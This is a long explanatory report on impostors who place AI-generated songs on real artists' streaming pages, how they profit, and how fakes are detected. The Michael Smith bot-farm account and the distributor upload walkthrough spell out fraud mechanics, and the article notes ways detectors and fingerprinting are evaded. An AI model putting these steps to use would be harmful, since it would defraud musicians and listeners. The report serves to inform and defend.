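The newest AI songs in that study date from February 2025, and generators have improved since. *Melody or Machine* (2025) gives some idea of how fast they improve. Its listeners heard pairs of songs without knowing their sources and chose the more realistic one. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The paper's own set of Udio songs scored 1093, and the Udio songs in an existing benchmark scored 887. By the usual Elo formula, listeners would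 choose a song from the paper's set over one from the benchmark about 77% of the time. The paper's Udio songs and its songs from another generator, Riffusion, also ranked above the human-made songs.

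## How does a fake song get onto a real artist's page?

An impostor usually submits the song to a distributor under the real artist's name. The distributor sends it to the streaming services, which list it among the artist's real releases. The impostor doesn't need to break into an account or produce a good imitation. A recording that ends up on the wrong artist's profile, through fraud or by mistake, is called a content mismatch.

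### From the upload form to the profile

Hearing Things' *Why Is It So Easy to Flood Streaming With AI Slop?* describes how uploading works at DistroKid. The writer had just interviewed John Ross of the band Wild Pink. A dance track called "Vibe Check" that Ross knew nothing about had appeared on the band's profiles. The writer used a DistroKid account, which cost $3.75 a month, to upload the interview audio as if it were a song.

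When the writer entered "Wild Pink" as the artist, the site displayed Ross's photo and latest album title, with a prompt to confirm that this was the right Wild Pink. The writer confirmed it, typed in a song title and ticked two boxes, declaring that the writer had made the recording and could collect its royalties, and that the release used no other artist's name without approval. The second declaration was false, but nothing on the form checked it. The writer stopped before pressing "Continue", which was the only step left.

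The answers on such a form become metadata, the information that travels with the audio file. Metadata includes the title, the performers, the owner and several identifiers. One is the International Standard Recording Code, which lets companies track a recording and pay for its use. This code doesn't stop impostors, because a new fake gets a new code. The identifier that matters here is the artist's profile ID, which lets a service tell apart two bands with the same name. By confirming the photo, the writer had in effect selected Ross's profile. If a delivery has only a name, the service has to work out which profile it belongs to and can guess wrong.

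The distributor then sends the file and metadata to Spotify, Apple Music, Tidal, YouTube and other services, which add the song to the artist's profile. Distributors often do this without any authentication, according to Michigan Public's *Your favorite band has a new single?* (2025). So the services rely on the distributor, which relies on the uploader, without anyone checking with the band.

The question about the photo helps prevent honest mistakes, but it also helps an impostor find the right artist. The tick boxes may make it easier to punish someone for lying, but they can't detect the lie. The identity checks that the IFPI recommends would only partly solve the problem. A passport can show that a customer is called John Smith, but not whether he plays in Wild Pink. Musicians also use stage names, and managers upload songs for them. Identity checks would mainly deter people who are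 afraid of being traced. To stop the others, someone would have to confirm the customer's connection to the artist.

### What the September 2026 investigation found

In *I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music*, Maiberg (2026), a reporter at the technology site 404 Media, described uploading a fake single to the pages of Lathe of Heaven, a punk band from Brooklyn, without the band's knowledge. Maiberg made the song, "Riding High", by giving Udio a simple prompt. On 10 September it appeared on the band's verified Spotify page and on its Apple Music, Tidal and Amazon Music pages. The vocals were not those of the band's singer, Gage Allison, and the cover looked nothing like the band's other artwork. Verification evidently applied to the page and not to each song on it.

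News coverage called this a loophole, and Maiberg noted that it had existed for years. The YouTuber Tank the Tech had already tried something similar, according to The Needle Drop's *Massive Problem on Spotify*. It took him less than ten minutes to join a distributor, upload an AI song and choose someone else's profile from a drop-down list. The distributor told him the song would be out in five to seven days.

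Maiberg's test showed that a fake could reach four large services, a year after Spotify announced tougher rules on impersonation. It was a single attempt, so it doesn't measure how many fakes the services or distributors block.

Some evidence suggests that other people were using the same method on a larger scale. *Spotify and YouTube Profiles of Legendary Jazz Musicians Hijacked* (Wilkins, August 2026) reported that spam farms had put AI music on the profiles of numerous jazz artists. A collective called Odette Child had found more than 300 AI tracks since July under the names of celebrities and dead jazz musicians, according to Begeek's *Spotify piégé par de faux morceaux IA sur de vraies pages d'artistes* (2026). Some cases involved Taylor Swift. The count of 300 is a minimum because it includes only what one group noticed in about two months.

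Maiberg concluded that neither the services nor the distributors were taking responsibility. Spotify says it is investing heavily in detection and working with distributors to block bad deliveries at the source, according to Begeek. Spotify was also testing a tool that lets artists approve releases before they appear.

### Four places a fake can appear

A fake song may appear on the artist's own profile or elsewhere, depending largely on the metadata the uploader enters. Its placement affects who is likely to notice it.

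| Placement | What the uploader enters | Who is likely to notice | How easy it is to spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The artist's own profile | The artist as main performer | Fans, the artist or the label, because the song sits among real releases | Easiest |
| A false guest credit | Another main performer, with the artist as a featured guest | People who check the artist's guest appearances | Fairly easy |
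| Another profile, with the artist's name in the title | An invented or borrowed performer name, and a title that mentions the artist | People who search for the artist's name | Harder, because covers and tributes also mention the artist |
| An unrelated name, with only the voice imitated | Nothing that mentions the artist | People who hear the song and recognise the voice, or software that compares voices | Hardest |

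A fake on the artist's own profile gets the most attention from fans, which helps the impostor at first but also leads to complaints. In January 2026, an AI song appeared on the Spotify profile of Ormella, a British folk singer with 83,000 monthly listeners. Chow (2026) reported in *AI Slop Is Flooding Streaming* that her keenest fans received a notification about the song, and many then wrote to ask whether it was really hers.

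A false guest credit is less noticeable. It is also more believable, because fans expect a collaboration to sound different from the artist's other work. None of the cases described here involved one, so it is hard to say how common they are.

DistroKid evidently knows that some fakes use an artist's name in the title, since the declaration on its form covers titles as well as performer names. A company could search its catalogue for "Beyoncé" in a few seconds, but someone would then have to separate the fakes from tributes, karaoke versions and songs about her.

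When the uploader leaves out the artist's name, a text search for that name won't find the song. "Heart on My Sleeve," for example, came out under the name Ghostwriter977. Such a song is a borderline deepfake, because a familiar voice alone may not amount to passing the recording off as the artist's work. That depends on what the uploader leads listeners to believe.

The British songwriter Benedict Cork had a related problem, although the impostor copied his song and not necessarily his voice. In late February 2026, Cork posted a clip of an unfinished song, which got more than 100,000 plays on TikTok. A few days later, a full version was on streaming services under the name Eduardo Arguelles. Chow reported that someone had used AI to add instruments, a second verse and a bridge. Cork found out because fans who were waiting for the song told him it was out. They would have had much more trouble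 spotting a fake that imitated his voice but had unfamiliar lyrics.

### Emily Portman, The Sweet Enoughs and Blaze Foley

The British folk musician Emily Portman learned of a fake in July 2025, when a fan congratulated her on a new album, though she had not released one since 2022. The album, "Orca", was on Spotify, Apple Music and other services, according to AFP's *'Easiest scam in the world'* (2025). Its song titles resembled ones she might have chosen, and the music imitated her instrumentation and lyrics. Portman believes someone trained an AI on her earlier albums, but a general music generator given a good description of her style might also have produced something similar. She quickly recognised the music as AI, but some listeners believed it was hers.

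From early 2025, Paul Bender, the Australian bassist of Hiatus Kaiyote, found four "bizarrely bad" AI songs on the profiles of another of his bands, The Sweet Enoughs, AFP reported. Bender complained that the music took six weeks to leave the band's Spotify profile, and even then Spotify had only moved it to a separate profile with the same name. The Needle Drop quoted Si Jay Gould of the band's label, Wondercore Island, who said that Spotify had apologised and suggested a "mapping issue" between artists with similar names.

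Moving a song to a new profile makes sense if two bands really share a name. In a case of fraud, the song stays online under the stolen name, and the uploader can presumably keep collecting royalties. Gould expected to need lawyers and trademark notices to remove the new profile, and the songs were still on the band's pages on other services.

Bender started a petition for better security, which about 24,000 people signed. He compared the upload process unfavourably with two-factor authentication, in which a user confirms a login with a second device. Two-factor authentication would help only if the confirmation request went to the artist, because an impostor can confirm a login to their own distributor account.

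On 14 July 2025, a new song called "Together" appeared on the Spotify page of Blaze Foley, a Texan country singer who died in 1989, according to Dexerto's *Spotify is reportedly publishing AI tracks from dead musicians*. 404 Media's *Spotify Publishes AI-Generated Songs From Dead Artists Without Permission* noted that the artwork showed a man who looked nothing like Foley. Craig McDonald, whose label Lost Art Records distributes Foley's music and manages the page, said that someone had uploaded the song without his or the label's permission and that it was nowhere near Foley's style, according to The Fader's *Spotify responds after AI-generated song appears on late country singer’s profile* (2025).

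Maiberg saw a fan's complaint about the song on Reddit, according to RNZ's *How an AI-generated song ended up on a dead artist's Spotify page*. The copyright line named a company called Syntax Error, which Maiberg couldn't find anywhere else online. The Next Web (2025) reported that a Spotify search for that name found more AI songs, including one under the name of Guy Clark, a country songwriter who died in 2016. The fake Foley song had come through SoundOn, a distributor that specialises in getting music onto TikTok. Spotify removed it after 404 Media published the story, at most about eight days after the song appeared.

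Portman and Bender waited between 24 hours and eight weeks for the services to act, according to AFP, which did not say how long each service took. Foley's label got a fairly quick result, but only after a news story. Spotify likewise promised to remove a fake Here We Go Magic song when a reporter asked about it, Michigan Public reported. Artists who complain without publicity may well wait longer than these cases suggest.

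### The distributors' side

Open access lets musicians release songs without a record deal. DistroKid says it delivers about 40% of all new music worldwide, for more than four million artists (Boles, 2026, *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit*). Many beginners would struggle to prove they own their stage name, because they have no contract, trademark or earlier release.

Stricter enforcement can also hurt the people it should protect. In October 2026, *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit* (Houghton, 2026) reported that DistroKid was aggressively purging tracks and that some affected artists said they had done nothing wrong. A week later, Houghton added that those artists also faced slow customer support.

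DistroKid uses software to detect AI music, and it rejects the claim that its filtering is inadequate. But detecting AI music doesn't verify who is uploading it. For the Lathe of Heaven fake, the useful warning would have been that a new customer was claiming an established band's profile.

A distributor could do this check without listening to every song, by asking for proof only when an account first claims an existing profile and letting later releases from that account through. Universal and Sony say DistroKid delivered nearly 12 million tracks to one large service between March and September 2026, or roughly 65,000 a day. Spending one minute on each would take nearly 140 people working eight hours a day.

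The delivery figure comes from a motion that the two labels filed in a Manhattan federal court on 14 October 2026. Nehrkorn (2026), in *Universal und Sony wollen DistroKid zur Herausgabe von KI-Daten zwingen*, reports that they want the court to enforce a September subpoena (a legal demand for evidence). They seek details of DistroKid's detection tools and monthly figures for how many tracks it scanned, how many it flagged as AI and what royalties those tracks earned.

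The labels want the data for their case against Suno. Suno's fair use defence depends partly on whether AI music displaces human work in the market, and Suno doesn't record where its users' songs end up. According to the labels, DistroKid had not handed over any documents and considered the data irrelevant because it had nothing to do with training. In public, DistroKid stressed that it was a third party in the case and promised to cooperate.

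Universal, without Sony, had also sued DistroKid directly on 15 September, mostly over issues other than deepfakes. Universal accuses DistroKid of distributing sped-up and slowed-down copies of its recordings, and of posing as an opponent of AI spam while flooding services with it. On 4 December DistroKid asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that Universal had identified only five instances, among tens of millions of recordings, in which DistroKid kept distributing tracks that services had not flagged. It also said that Universal owns distributors, such as CD Baby and FUGA, that would face the same objections, Boles reported.

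DistroKid also argues that it earns nothing extra when a customer uploads more songs, because it charges a flat fee. That is true, but the company still earns money from an impostor's subscription, and the flat fee lets the impostor upload more fakes at no extra charge.

Boles also cited a count of 1,551 AI tracks, 75.8% of which DistroKid had distributed. People had submitted those tracks to AI music charts, so they were probably open about using AI. The figure is therefore weak evidence about which distributors impostors prefer.

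### Why impostors target both stars and unknowns

Stars attract impostors because many people search for their music. Even a small share of the searches for Beyoncé can bring a fake more plays than a little-known singer gets in a year. But stars have labels, managers and publicists who will press for quick removal, so the impostor may have only a short time to profit.

Less famous artists are attractive targets because a fake may last longer on their pages. Luke Temple of Here We Go Magic, which had released nothing since 2015, told Michigan Public that targeting bands like his made sense because "who's to say we're even checking". Spotify acknowledges that profiles without active management are especially vulnerable, according to Begeek. Dead artists can't check their pages, and their fans may mistake a new song for a recording from the archives.

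Each of these fakes gets few plays, so the impostor needs many of them. Maiberg suggested to RNZ that scammers had moved from putting one song on Beyoncé's page to putting one on each of hundreds of smaller pages. Ormella's case fits this. The song on her profile got about a thousand plays on its first day, worth a few dollars, and she told Chow that the same recording had appeared on another singer's pages with different titles and artwork. She said she had a big enough audience to be worth targeting but wasn't famous enough to get real protection.

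It is less clear that impostors have moved away from stars. Odette Child was still finding fakes under famous names in 2026, and Sony's requests were rising. The known cases also can't show how fakes are divided between famous and obscure artists, because they include only fakes that somebody noticed. Foley's case was discovered because one fan looked at his page and was annoyed enough to post about it.

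## How do the fakes make money, and who loses it?

An impostor collects royalties from a fake the same way a musician does from a genuine song. The streaming service counts the plays and pays the distributor, and the distributor pays whoever uploaded the recording. The service pays royalties out of a limited sum, so paying the impostor leaves less for other musicians. Which musicians lose money depends on who was listening and what they would otherwise have played.

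### The royalty pool

Most streaming services set aside part of their revenue as a royalty pool and divide it by share of plays, instead of paying a fixed price per play. An artist with 1% of the month's plays gets 1% of the pool. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) names Spotify and Apple Music among the companies that use this method, called the pro rata model.

*United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), the US Department of Justice's indictment in a streaming fraud case, describes two kinds of royalty pool. One pays artists for recordings, through their labels and distributors, and the other pays songwriters and publishers for compositions, through collecting organisations. If an impostor makes an AI version of Freddie Mercury sing someone else's hit, the impostor collects the royalties for the recording, but the hit's writers should still receive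 the songwriting royalties, provided the collecting organisation recognises the song.

Suppose a service has $1,000,000 to share out for a month with 250 million plays, so each play is worth $0.004. One artist has 10 million of those plays and would normally earn $40,000. An impostor uploads a fake under that artist's name, and it gets 500,000 plays. These numbers don't come from any real service.

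| Who played the fake | Impostor gets | Real artist gets | Everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no fake) | $0 | $40,000 | $960,000 |
| Fans who would have played the real artist | $2,000 | $38,000 | $960,000 |
| Fans who would have played other artists | $2,000 | $40,000 | $958,000 |
| Bots, which add extra plays | $1,996 | $39,920 | $958,084 |

The impostor earns about $2,000 whether fans or bots play the fake. If fans play it instead of the artist's real songs, that artist bears the whole loss. If bots play it, the total rises to 250.5 million plays, so each play is worth slightly less than $0.004 and every rights holder in the pool loses about 0.2%, which most of them would never notice.

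Real cases probably fall in between, because some people who played the fake would otherwise have chosen another artist or switched off. If a fifth of the 500,000 plays replaced plays of the artist's own songs, the artist would lose about $400 that way. Outsiders can't work out that fraction, and even a service would have to estimate it, perhaps by checking whether plays of the real songs fell while the fake was online.

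Some services also require a minimum number of plays before they pay royalties. Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. This makes it less profitable to upload thousands of tracks that hardly anyone hears, but a fake under a known artist's name can easily reach the minimum. The fake on the folk singer Ormella's profile got about 1,000 plays on its first day.

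An impostor may also get nothing if the service spots the fake early and withholds the money. Sony hasn't said publicly how often this happened with the songs it counted, or whether any withheld money went to the real artists.

### Deceiving fans and faking listeners

Impersonators deceive fans about who made a song, and they earn the most when a few songs attract a lot of plays. Streaming fraud instead uses bots to deceive the service about who is listening. The bots are less likely to be caught if they play each song only a little, because a sudden jump in plays of an unknown track looks suspicious. Using a famous artist's name also makes this fraud riskier, since fans and label staff are watching that name.

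An impostor could still use bots to push a fake up the list of an artist's most popular songs, where real fans would find it. The artist's fame might also hide the bots, because a million plays in a week wouldn't look unusual for a new Styles song. The impostor wouldn't need technical skill, since companies sell fake plays. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, these companies present the service as a valid way for musicians to build their brand. However, the known details of the fakes on Emily Portman's, Blaze Foley's and Ormella's pages don't show whether bots played them.

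Press reports of Sony's figure often mixed up the two schemes, understandably given the timing. Sony gave the figure on 18 March at an event where the IFPI's chief executive spoke mostly about streaming fraud. The next day, Michael Smith, an American, pleaded guilty in the best-known streaming fraud case. The BBC's story about Sony also included the 10% estimate for fraudulent content, and Aristegui Noticias reported Sony's October total alongside the $2.2 billion estimate for losses to fraud.

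Sony's figure of more than 135,000 songs includes no information about plays, so it can't show how many of the songs were part of bot schemes, how much any of them earned, or whether fakes of Sony's artists account for the billions.

### The Michael Smith case

Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran a streaming fraud from 2017 to 2024 using hundreds of thousands of AI songs. Smith released the songs under randomly generated names, and the charges don't involve cloned voices or real artists' profiles. The case is still useful here because the court papers describe in detail how someone turns AI music into royalties.

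According to the indictment, Smith bought email addresses in bulk, used them to open accounts on Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music in invented names, and paid people to do the tedious data entry. Most of the accounts were on family plans, which cost the least per user. To make the payments look unrelated, Smith got debit cards from a company that supplied them to businesses, and told it that the invented people were employees. Small programs kept the accounts playing songs in browser tabs on rented cloud computers. Smith used virtual private networks to hide that all the accounts operated from one house.

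Smith estimated the income in an email on 20 October 2017. There were 52 cloud accounts with 20 bot accounts each, or 1,040 bots in total. Each bot could play about 636 songs a day, or one about every two and a quarter minutes around the clock, which comes to 661,440 plays a day for all of them. At half a cent per play, that would bring in $3,307.20 a day, or $1,207,128 a year. The pro rata model is vulnerable to this because each account would generate about $95 a month in royalties, far more than a subscription costs. If services instead divided each subscriber's fee among the artists that subscriber played, a bot account could never earn more than its subscription cost.

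These were Smith's own estimates, made a year before the AI songs came into use. Music Business Worldwide gave 661,440 plays a day as the operation's peak, but later evidence suggests a much higher number. In February 2024 Smith boasted of over 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, which averages about 2.1 million plays a day at $0.003 each. Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs* reports that the AI songs got 80.9 million plays on YouTube Music alone in April 2023, or about 2.7 million a day. This was nearly nine times as many as Taylor Swift's entire catalogue. At times Smith had as many as 10,000 active accounts.

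#### Why Smith needed AI

Smith's main problem was a shortage of songs. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," Smith wrote to an accomplice in May 2019. Smith had first used the catalogue of a music publicist, and later tried selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither provided enough songs.

In 2018 Smith began working with the head of an AI music company and a music promoter. Under a February 2019 contract, the company would supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for the greater of $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue. The company's head told Smith that this was not music but "instant music". The files arrived with random characters for names, and Smith gave them titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and performers such as Calm Knuckles and Camel Edible. Hardly any people would hear the songs, so they did not have to sound good.

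The indictment is slightly misleading about how thinly Smith spread the plays. Prosecutors wrote that a billion plays spread over tens of thousands of songs would give each song only a couple of plays, but each would actually get tens of thousands. With 50,000 songs, for example, each would get 20,000 plays.

A minimum-play rule like Spotify's might have made Smith's scheme harder. Four billion plays, spread evenly over 200,000 songs, four services and five years, come to 1,000 plays per song on each service each year, which is right at Spotify's threshold. To stay safely above it, Smith would have had to play fewer songs more often, the pattern that got songs taken down.

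#### The warnings and the sentence

Companies noticed the fraud and warned Smith before most of the 4 billion plays took place. In March 2018, a distributor told him that a song showed signs of streaming abuse. That October, after more reports, it planned to remove all of his releases. Smith replied that this was "absolutely wrong and crazy!" In March 2019, a streaming service reached the same conclusion, and Smith demanded proof and accused it of slander.

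The indictment mentions three distributors, so Smith evidently had others to use when one became suspicious. This supports the IFPI's proposal that companies share information about offenders.

The Mechanical Licensing Collective, an American nonprofit that collects some songwriting royalties, stopped paying Smith in spring 2023. Smith's representatives insisted that a human had made the songs. The collective says it identified the fraud early and kept those royalties from being diverted, according to Music Business Worldwide. If so, the songwriters' pool was better protected than the pool for recordings.

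Prosecutors charged Smith in September 2024 with wire fraud, wire fraud conspiracy and money laundering conspiracy. Smith pleaded guilty to the wire fraud conspiracy on 19 March 2026 and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64. That is less than the $10 million in the indictment and the $12 million in Smith's email. The forfeiture amount is the safest to use because it was part of a plea deal and Smith may have exaggerated in the email.

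Judge John Koeltl sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison on 6 October, after the sentencing had been due on 29 July, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The department described the case as the first criminal case of its kind. Smith will then serve two years of supervised release, according to Cowen's *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison* (2026). A Danish court convicted a man of a similar fraud in 2024, according to CMU's *American man pleads guilty to multi million dollar streaming fraud*.

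*Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reported that prosecutors had wanted closer to four years. Smith's lawyers had asked for no prison time, arguing partly that the scheme had little effect on any artist or songwriter. Prosecutors and industry groups disputed that claim.

The lawyers had a point that each musician lost little. The forfeited sum was a little over $1 million a year, while streaming brought the record industry about $22 billion in 2025. At that rate, a musician who earned $10,000 a year from streaming lost roughly 50 cents a year to Smith. The true loss was probably somewhat higher, because the industry earned less from streaming in earlier years. But the small losses added up to $8 million, and each musician would lose more if many people ran similar schemes. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told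 the court that a perceived lack of legal risk encourages this kind of fraud.

More than $1.3 million of the royalties went onto the debit cards that paid for the bots' subscriptions. Streaming services pay part of their subscription income into the royalty pools, so other musicians lost a little less overall than Smith took in.

### What Deezer's figures show about fake plays

Deezer's data suggest that bots generate most plays of the fully AI-generated tracks on its service, which draw only 1% to 3% of all plays. In January 2026, Deezer (2026) reported that up to 85% of plays of these tracks were fraudulent in 2025, "depending on the month". Across the whole catalogue, the share was 8%, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. In the worst month, a play of an AI track was therefore about ten times as likely to be fraudulent as the average play.

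The 85% figure is a monthly maximum, not an average. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) omits this and gives 85% as the share for 2025.

Even if AI tracks had the maximum 3% of all plays on Deezer, over two thirds of the fake plays went to tracks that weren't fully AI-generated. If 85% of the AI tracks' plays were fraudulent, they made up about 2.5 percentage points of the 8% of all plays that were fake. This fits the Smith case, since Smith was faking plays before he had AI songs.

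Real people may not be listening to AI music much more than before. Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) reported in September 2025 that AI tracks made up about 0.5% of plays, and that up to 70% of those plays were fraudulent. That leaves real listeners with about 0.15% of all plays, compared with between 0.15% and 0.45% in the newer figures. These estimates are rough because they combine monthly maximums with averages, but they suggest that bots account for much of the increase in plays.

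Deezer also concludes that fraud is the main purpose of uploading AI music, but this doesn't follow from the share of plays that are fraudulent. If hobbyists uploaded 95 of 100 AI tracks and got 10 plays each, while a fraudster uploaded the other five and had bots play each one 1,100 times, about 85% of the plays would be fraudulent even though only 5% of the tracks were uploaded for fraud. Deezer may have other evidence about uploaders' motives, but it would need to count tracks or uploaders to support the claim.

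Applying the 85% to deepfakes of famous singers would be a bigger mistake, because bots could account for a much lower share of their plays, even if the deception is worse. Most fully AI-generated tracks probably imitate nobody in particular, and a track under a name like Calm Knuckles gets few plays unless someone fakes them. A song on Beyoncé's profile already has an audience.

Deezer also uses "fraudulent" to describe streams, rather than the songs themselves. If a fan plays a fake Beyoncé song believing it's real, a system that looks for bots should count the play as legitimate, so a deepfake could fool many listeners and still have a fraud rate of zero.

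The figures may not apply to other services either. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and says such measures have held down their share of plays. It also doesn't pay for plays it identifies as fraudulent, so the 85% doesn't measure money lost on Deezer. More real people could be hearing AI tracks on a service that recommends them like any others, and a service with weaker fraud detection could be paying more for bot plays.

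### How strong is the evidence of "direct commercial harm"?

Sony says the fakes cause direct commercial harm to its artists. Sony or its executives have cited lost royalties, disrupted releases and damaged reputations, each of which involves fans mistaking a fake for the real thing. There is good evidence that some of this happens, but no public evidence measures how much of it happens to Sony's artists.

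Sony has published the number of requests but not the number of plays, so the lost royalties are hard to estimate. They should be the easiest loss to measure, because services count every play. If each of the 135,000 requests concerned a different song with 1,000 plays, the songs would have earned $540,000 in total at $0.004 a play. With 500,000 plays each, they would have earned $270 million. The low end seems more likely for most of the songs, since few uploads get half a million plays, but a handful of hits could raise the total considerably. Even an exact figure for the impostors' earnings wouldn't show how much came from Sony's artists and how much from everyone else paid from the same pool.

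The large estimates in circulation aren't specific to deepfakes. Deezer cites a forecast that AI could put nearly 25% of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, at risk by 2028. The forecast comes from a study by CISAC, an international body for songwriters' collecting organisations, and the consultancy PMP Strategy, and it covers AI's effect on creators' income as a whole. A musician could lose work to AI background music, for example, without being impersonated. Deezer also took part in the study, so the study doesn't independently confirm Deezer's warnings.

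There is less evidence on disrupted releases. In the closest documented case, someone else released a full version of Benedict Cork's song before he could. It isn't clear how many plays or sales he lost, and fans might even have stayed interested.

Sony could investigate this with its own data by comparing releases that attracted many fakes with similar releases that attracted few, to see whether the real songs did worse in the first weeks. The most popular releases presumably attract the most fakes, so a comparison that ignored popularity might make it look as though fakes help sales.

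Fakes could plausibly damage an artist's reputation, especially when they are as bad as the ones on The Sweet Enoughs' pages. A new listener who heard one of these first might not come back. But an obviously wrong song may only make fans angry with the streaming service. Researchers could test this by playing a fake to one group of listeners and a real song to another, then asking both groups what they think of the artist. The listening tests described earlier don't answer this question, because participants were asked whether music was AI-generated.

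The strongest evidence is for the claim that fakes mislead fans, although it consists of individual cases such as Portman's and Ormella's. These cases show that fakes fool at least some people who know the artist, but they can't show how often this happens, because someone who believes a fake has no reason to write to the artist about it.

Artists and labels also spend time and money finding the fakes and getting them removed, even if a fake gets no plays. For a small band, a few hours of the musicians' time could easily be worth more than the royalties the impostor collected.

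## How are the fakes found?

In early 2025, Sony's teams had to search streaming services for fakes by hand and report each unauthorised copy, according to music executives cited in The Decoder's *Sony Music takes down more than 75,000 AI-generated copies of songs*.

Press reports don't describe the procedure, but a label knows what its artists have released. An employee can open Harry Styles's page on a streaming service, compare it with Sony's own list and report anything that doesn't belong, without having to determine whether it was made with AI. If Sony checked 1,000 artists on five services and each page took two minutes, four full-time employees could finish in about a week. Fakes that aren't on an artist's page take much longer to find, because someone has to search for them and listen.

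Kooker said in London that Sony was also investing in companies that build tools to identify misuse, though his quoted remarks don't name any. Vermillio sells one such tool, TraceID. Its *AI Deepfakes Are Everywhere, But Music Is Taking the Hardest Hit* argues that most labels and artists have no reliable way to monitor unlicensed imitations, and offers TraceID as the answer. This is a sales pitch, and a label would want to know how often TraceID misses a fake or flags a genuine song.

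Music Business Worldwide, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that researchers at Sony Music's parent, Sony Group, have developed a way to identify copyrighted music embedded in AI-generated tracks. The method could help songwriters claim compensation, but it addresses a different problem from voice imitation, since a fake can copy Beyoncé's voice without borrowing noticeably from any of her songs.

### Four ways to search

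| Method | What it compares | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching names and metadata | The artist, title and uploader with the label's list of releases | Fakes under the artist's name, with or without AI | Imitations under another name |
| Audio fingerprinting | The recording with a database of known recordings | Copies of real songs, and repeat uploads of known fakes | Newly made recordings |
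| AI-music detection | The sound with traces that AI generators leave | Output from familiar generators, whoever it imitates | Unfamiliar generators, some edited audio and human mimics |
| Singer recognition | The voice with recordings of known singers | Close imitations under any name | Poor imitations |

Searching for artists' names works well for finding the fakes on Emily Portman's and Blaze Foley's artist pages, however good the imitation is, but not for finding songs like "Heart on My Sleeve" that leave out the artist's name.

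Audio fingerprinting reduces a recording to a compact pattern, such as the strongest frequencies at each moment, and looks for the same pattern in a database. Phone apps that name the song playing in a shop work this way. Two copies of one recording contain the same sounds at the same times, so they match. A new deepfake isn't a copy of an existing recording, so a fingerprint search finds no match even if the voice is a perfect imitation.

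Fingerprinting is still useful in some cases. If an impostor puts a cloned voice over the original backing track, the song could produce a partial match. Once someone has found a fake, a service can also add it to the database and block later uploads. This would help with Sony's complaint that the same content keeps reappearing, and with cases like Ormella's, where the same fake turned up on two singers' pages. But some people will still evade it. *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025) notes that people on social networks often alter audio slightly to get past fingerprinting.

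AI-music detection is used to tell whether AI made a song, while singer recognition is used to tell whether the song imitates a particular artist. Both methods analyse sound, and no analysis of sound can show whether the artist gave permission.

### The traces that generators leave

Most AI-music detectors look for faint marks from the last step of generation, when a decoder expands compressed data into sound. They don't analyze the melody or the lyrics.

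The decoder works in stages, each of which turns a coarse signal into a finer one by applying the same small set of weights at a fixed interval. This adds a faint, regular ripple to the sound, which appears as narrow peaks on a chart of the song's frequencies. The peaks are usually too quiet to hear. If a stage receives *f* values per second, the peaks can fall at multiples of *f*, from 0 up to half the stage's output rate. For example, a stage that expands 8,000 values per second to 32,000 can leave peaks at 0, 8,000 and 16,000 hertz. Several stages in a row produce a denser pattern of peaks.

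In *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), researchers at Deezer proved mathematically that this happens. The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design, not on the music it learned from. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) reports that the peaks stayed in the same places when the researchers trained the same design on three different music collections. The pattern therefore remains useful for detection after retraining, though a new design can change it.

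Deezer's published detector finds these peaks by averaging the frequencies over the whole excerpt, which blurs the changing notes together but leaves the constant peaks. It then subtracts the smooth part of the resulting curve, keeps the range from 5,000 to 16,000 hertz, and gives each frequency a weight. If the weighted total is high enough, the detector labels the song as AI. This method was more than 99% accurate in the researchers' own experiments. A person can also check which peaks caused a decision, which would help a musician who disputes it.

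Other clues are easier to hear. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) describes AI piano passages with more than ten notes at once, guitar phrases that need notes beyond the end of the fretboard, and wind parts that leave the player no time to breathe. Some of the singing was meaningless syllables that fit the rhythm. These clues are easier to explain to a musician than a peak at 8,000 hertz, but they are weaker evidence because a human producer can also program an impossible piano part on a computer.

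### How researchers train a detector

Software can be trained to tell real songs from AI songs using a collection of each, but it may learn to rely on other differences between the collections. If the real songs are mostly classical and the AI songs mostly pop, the software may just learn to recognise classical music. It could also learn to recognise the file format.

Afchar and colleagues, who work at Deezer, avoided this by making artificial copies of real songs. They took 25,000 tracks from the Free Music Archive, an open collection, and ran each one through the parts of several music generators that compress and expand audio. This produced nine reconstructions of each track, with the same tune, singer and file quality as the original. The only consistent difference was the marks left by the decoder, the part that expands the audio, so the software had to learn to detect those.

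The best version identified 99.8% of the test excerpts correctly, from snippets less than a second long. It also caught 99.9% of snippets from 50 songs that MusicGen had generated from written prompts, even though the researchers had trained it only on reconstructions of human music. Some of those reconstructions were made with the decoder that MusicGen uses, so the result doesn't show how well the software would work on music from an unfamiliar decoder.

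Other researchers have reported similar scores under good conditions. Liu and colleagues tested 11 detectors on a collection of more than 361,000 tracks, including output from ten generators. Five detectors that analyse spectrograms scored between 99.5% and 99.8% when their accuracy rates on AI and human music were averaged. Deezer's published method scored 97.6%. Two commercial products did much worse. Ircam Amplify missed 29% of the AI tracks, and Resemble AI, which is better known for detecting fake speech, wrongly flagged 71% of the human ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the commercial products, because the researchers had trained the other nine detectors on music from the same collection.

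### Unfamiliar generators and edited audio

Detectors often do much worse on music from generators they weren't trained on. When Afchar and colleagues trained their software on one family of decoders and tested it on another, it usually caught almost nothing. The software seems to label music as human-made unless it detects a specific mark. A low AI score therefore means only that the software found no mark it was trained to detect, not that a person probably made the song.

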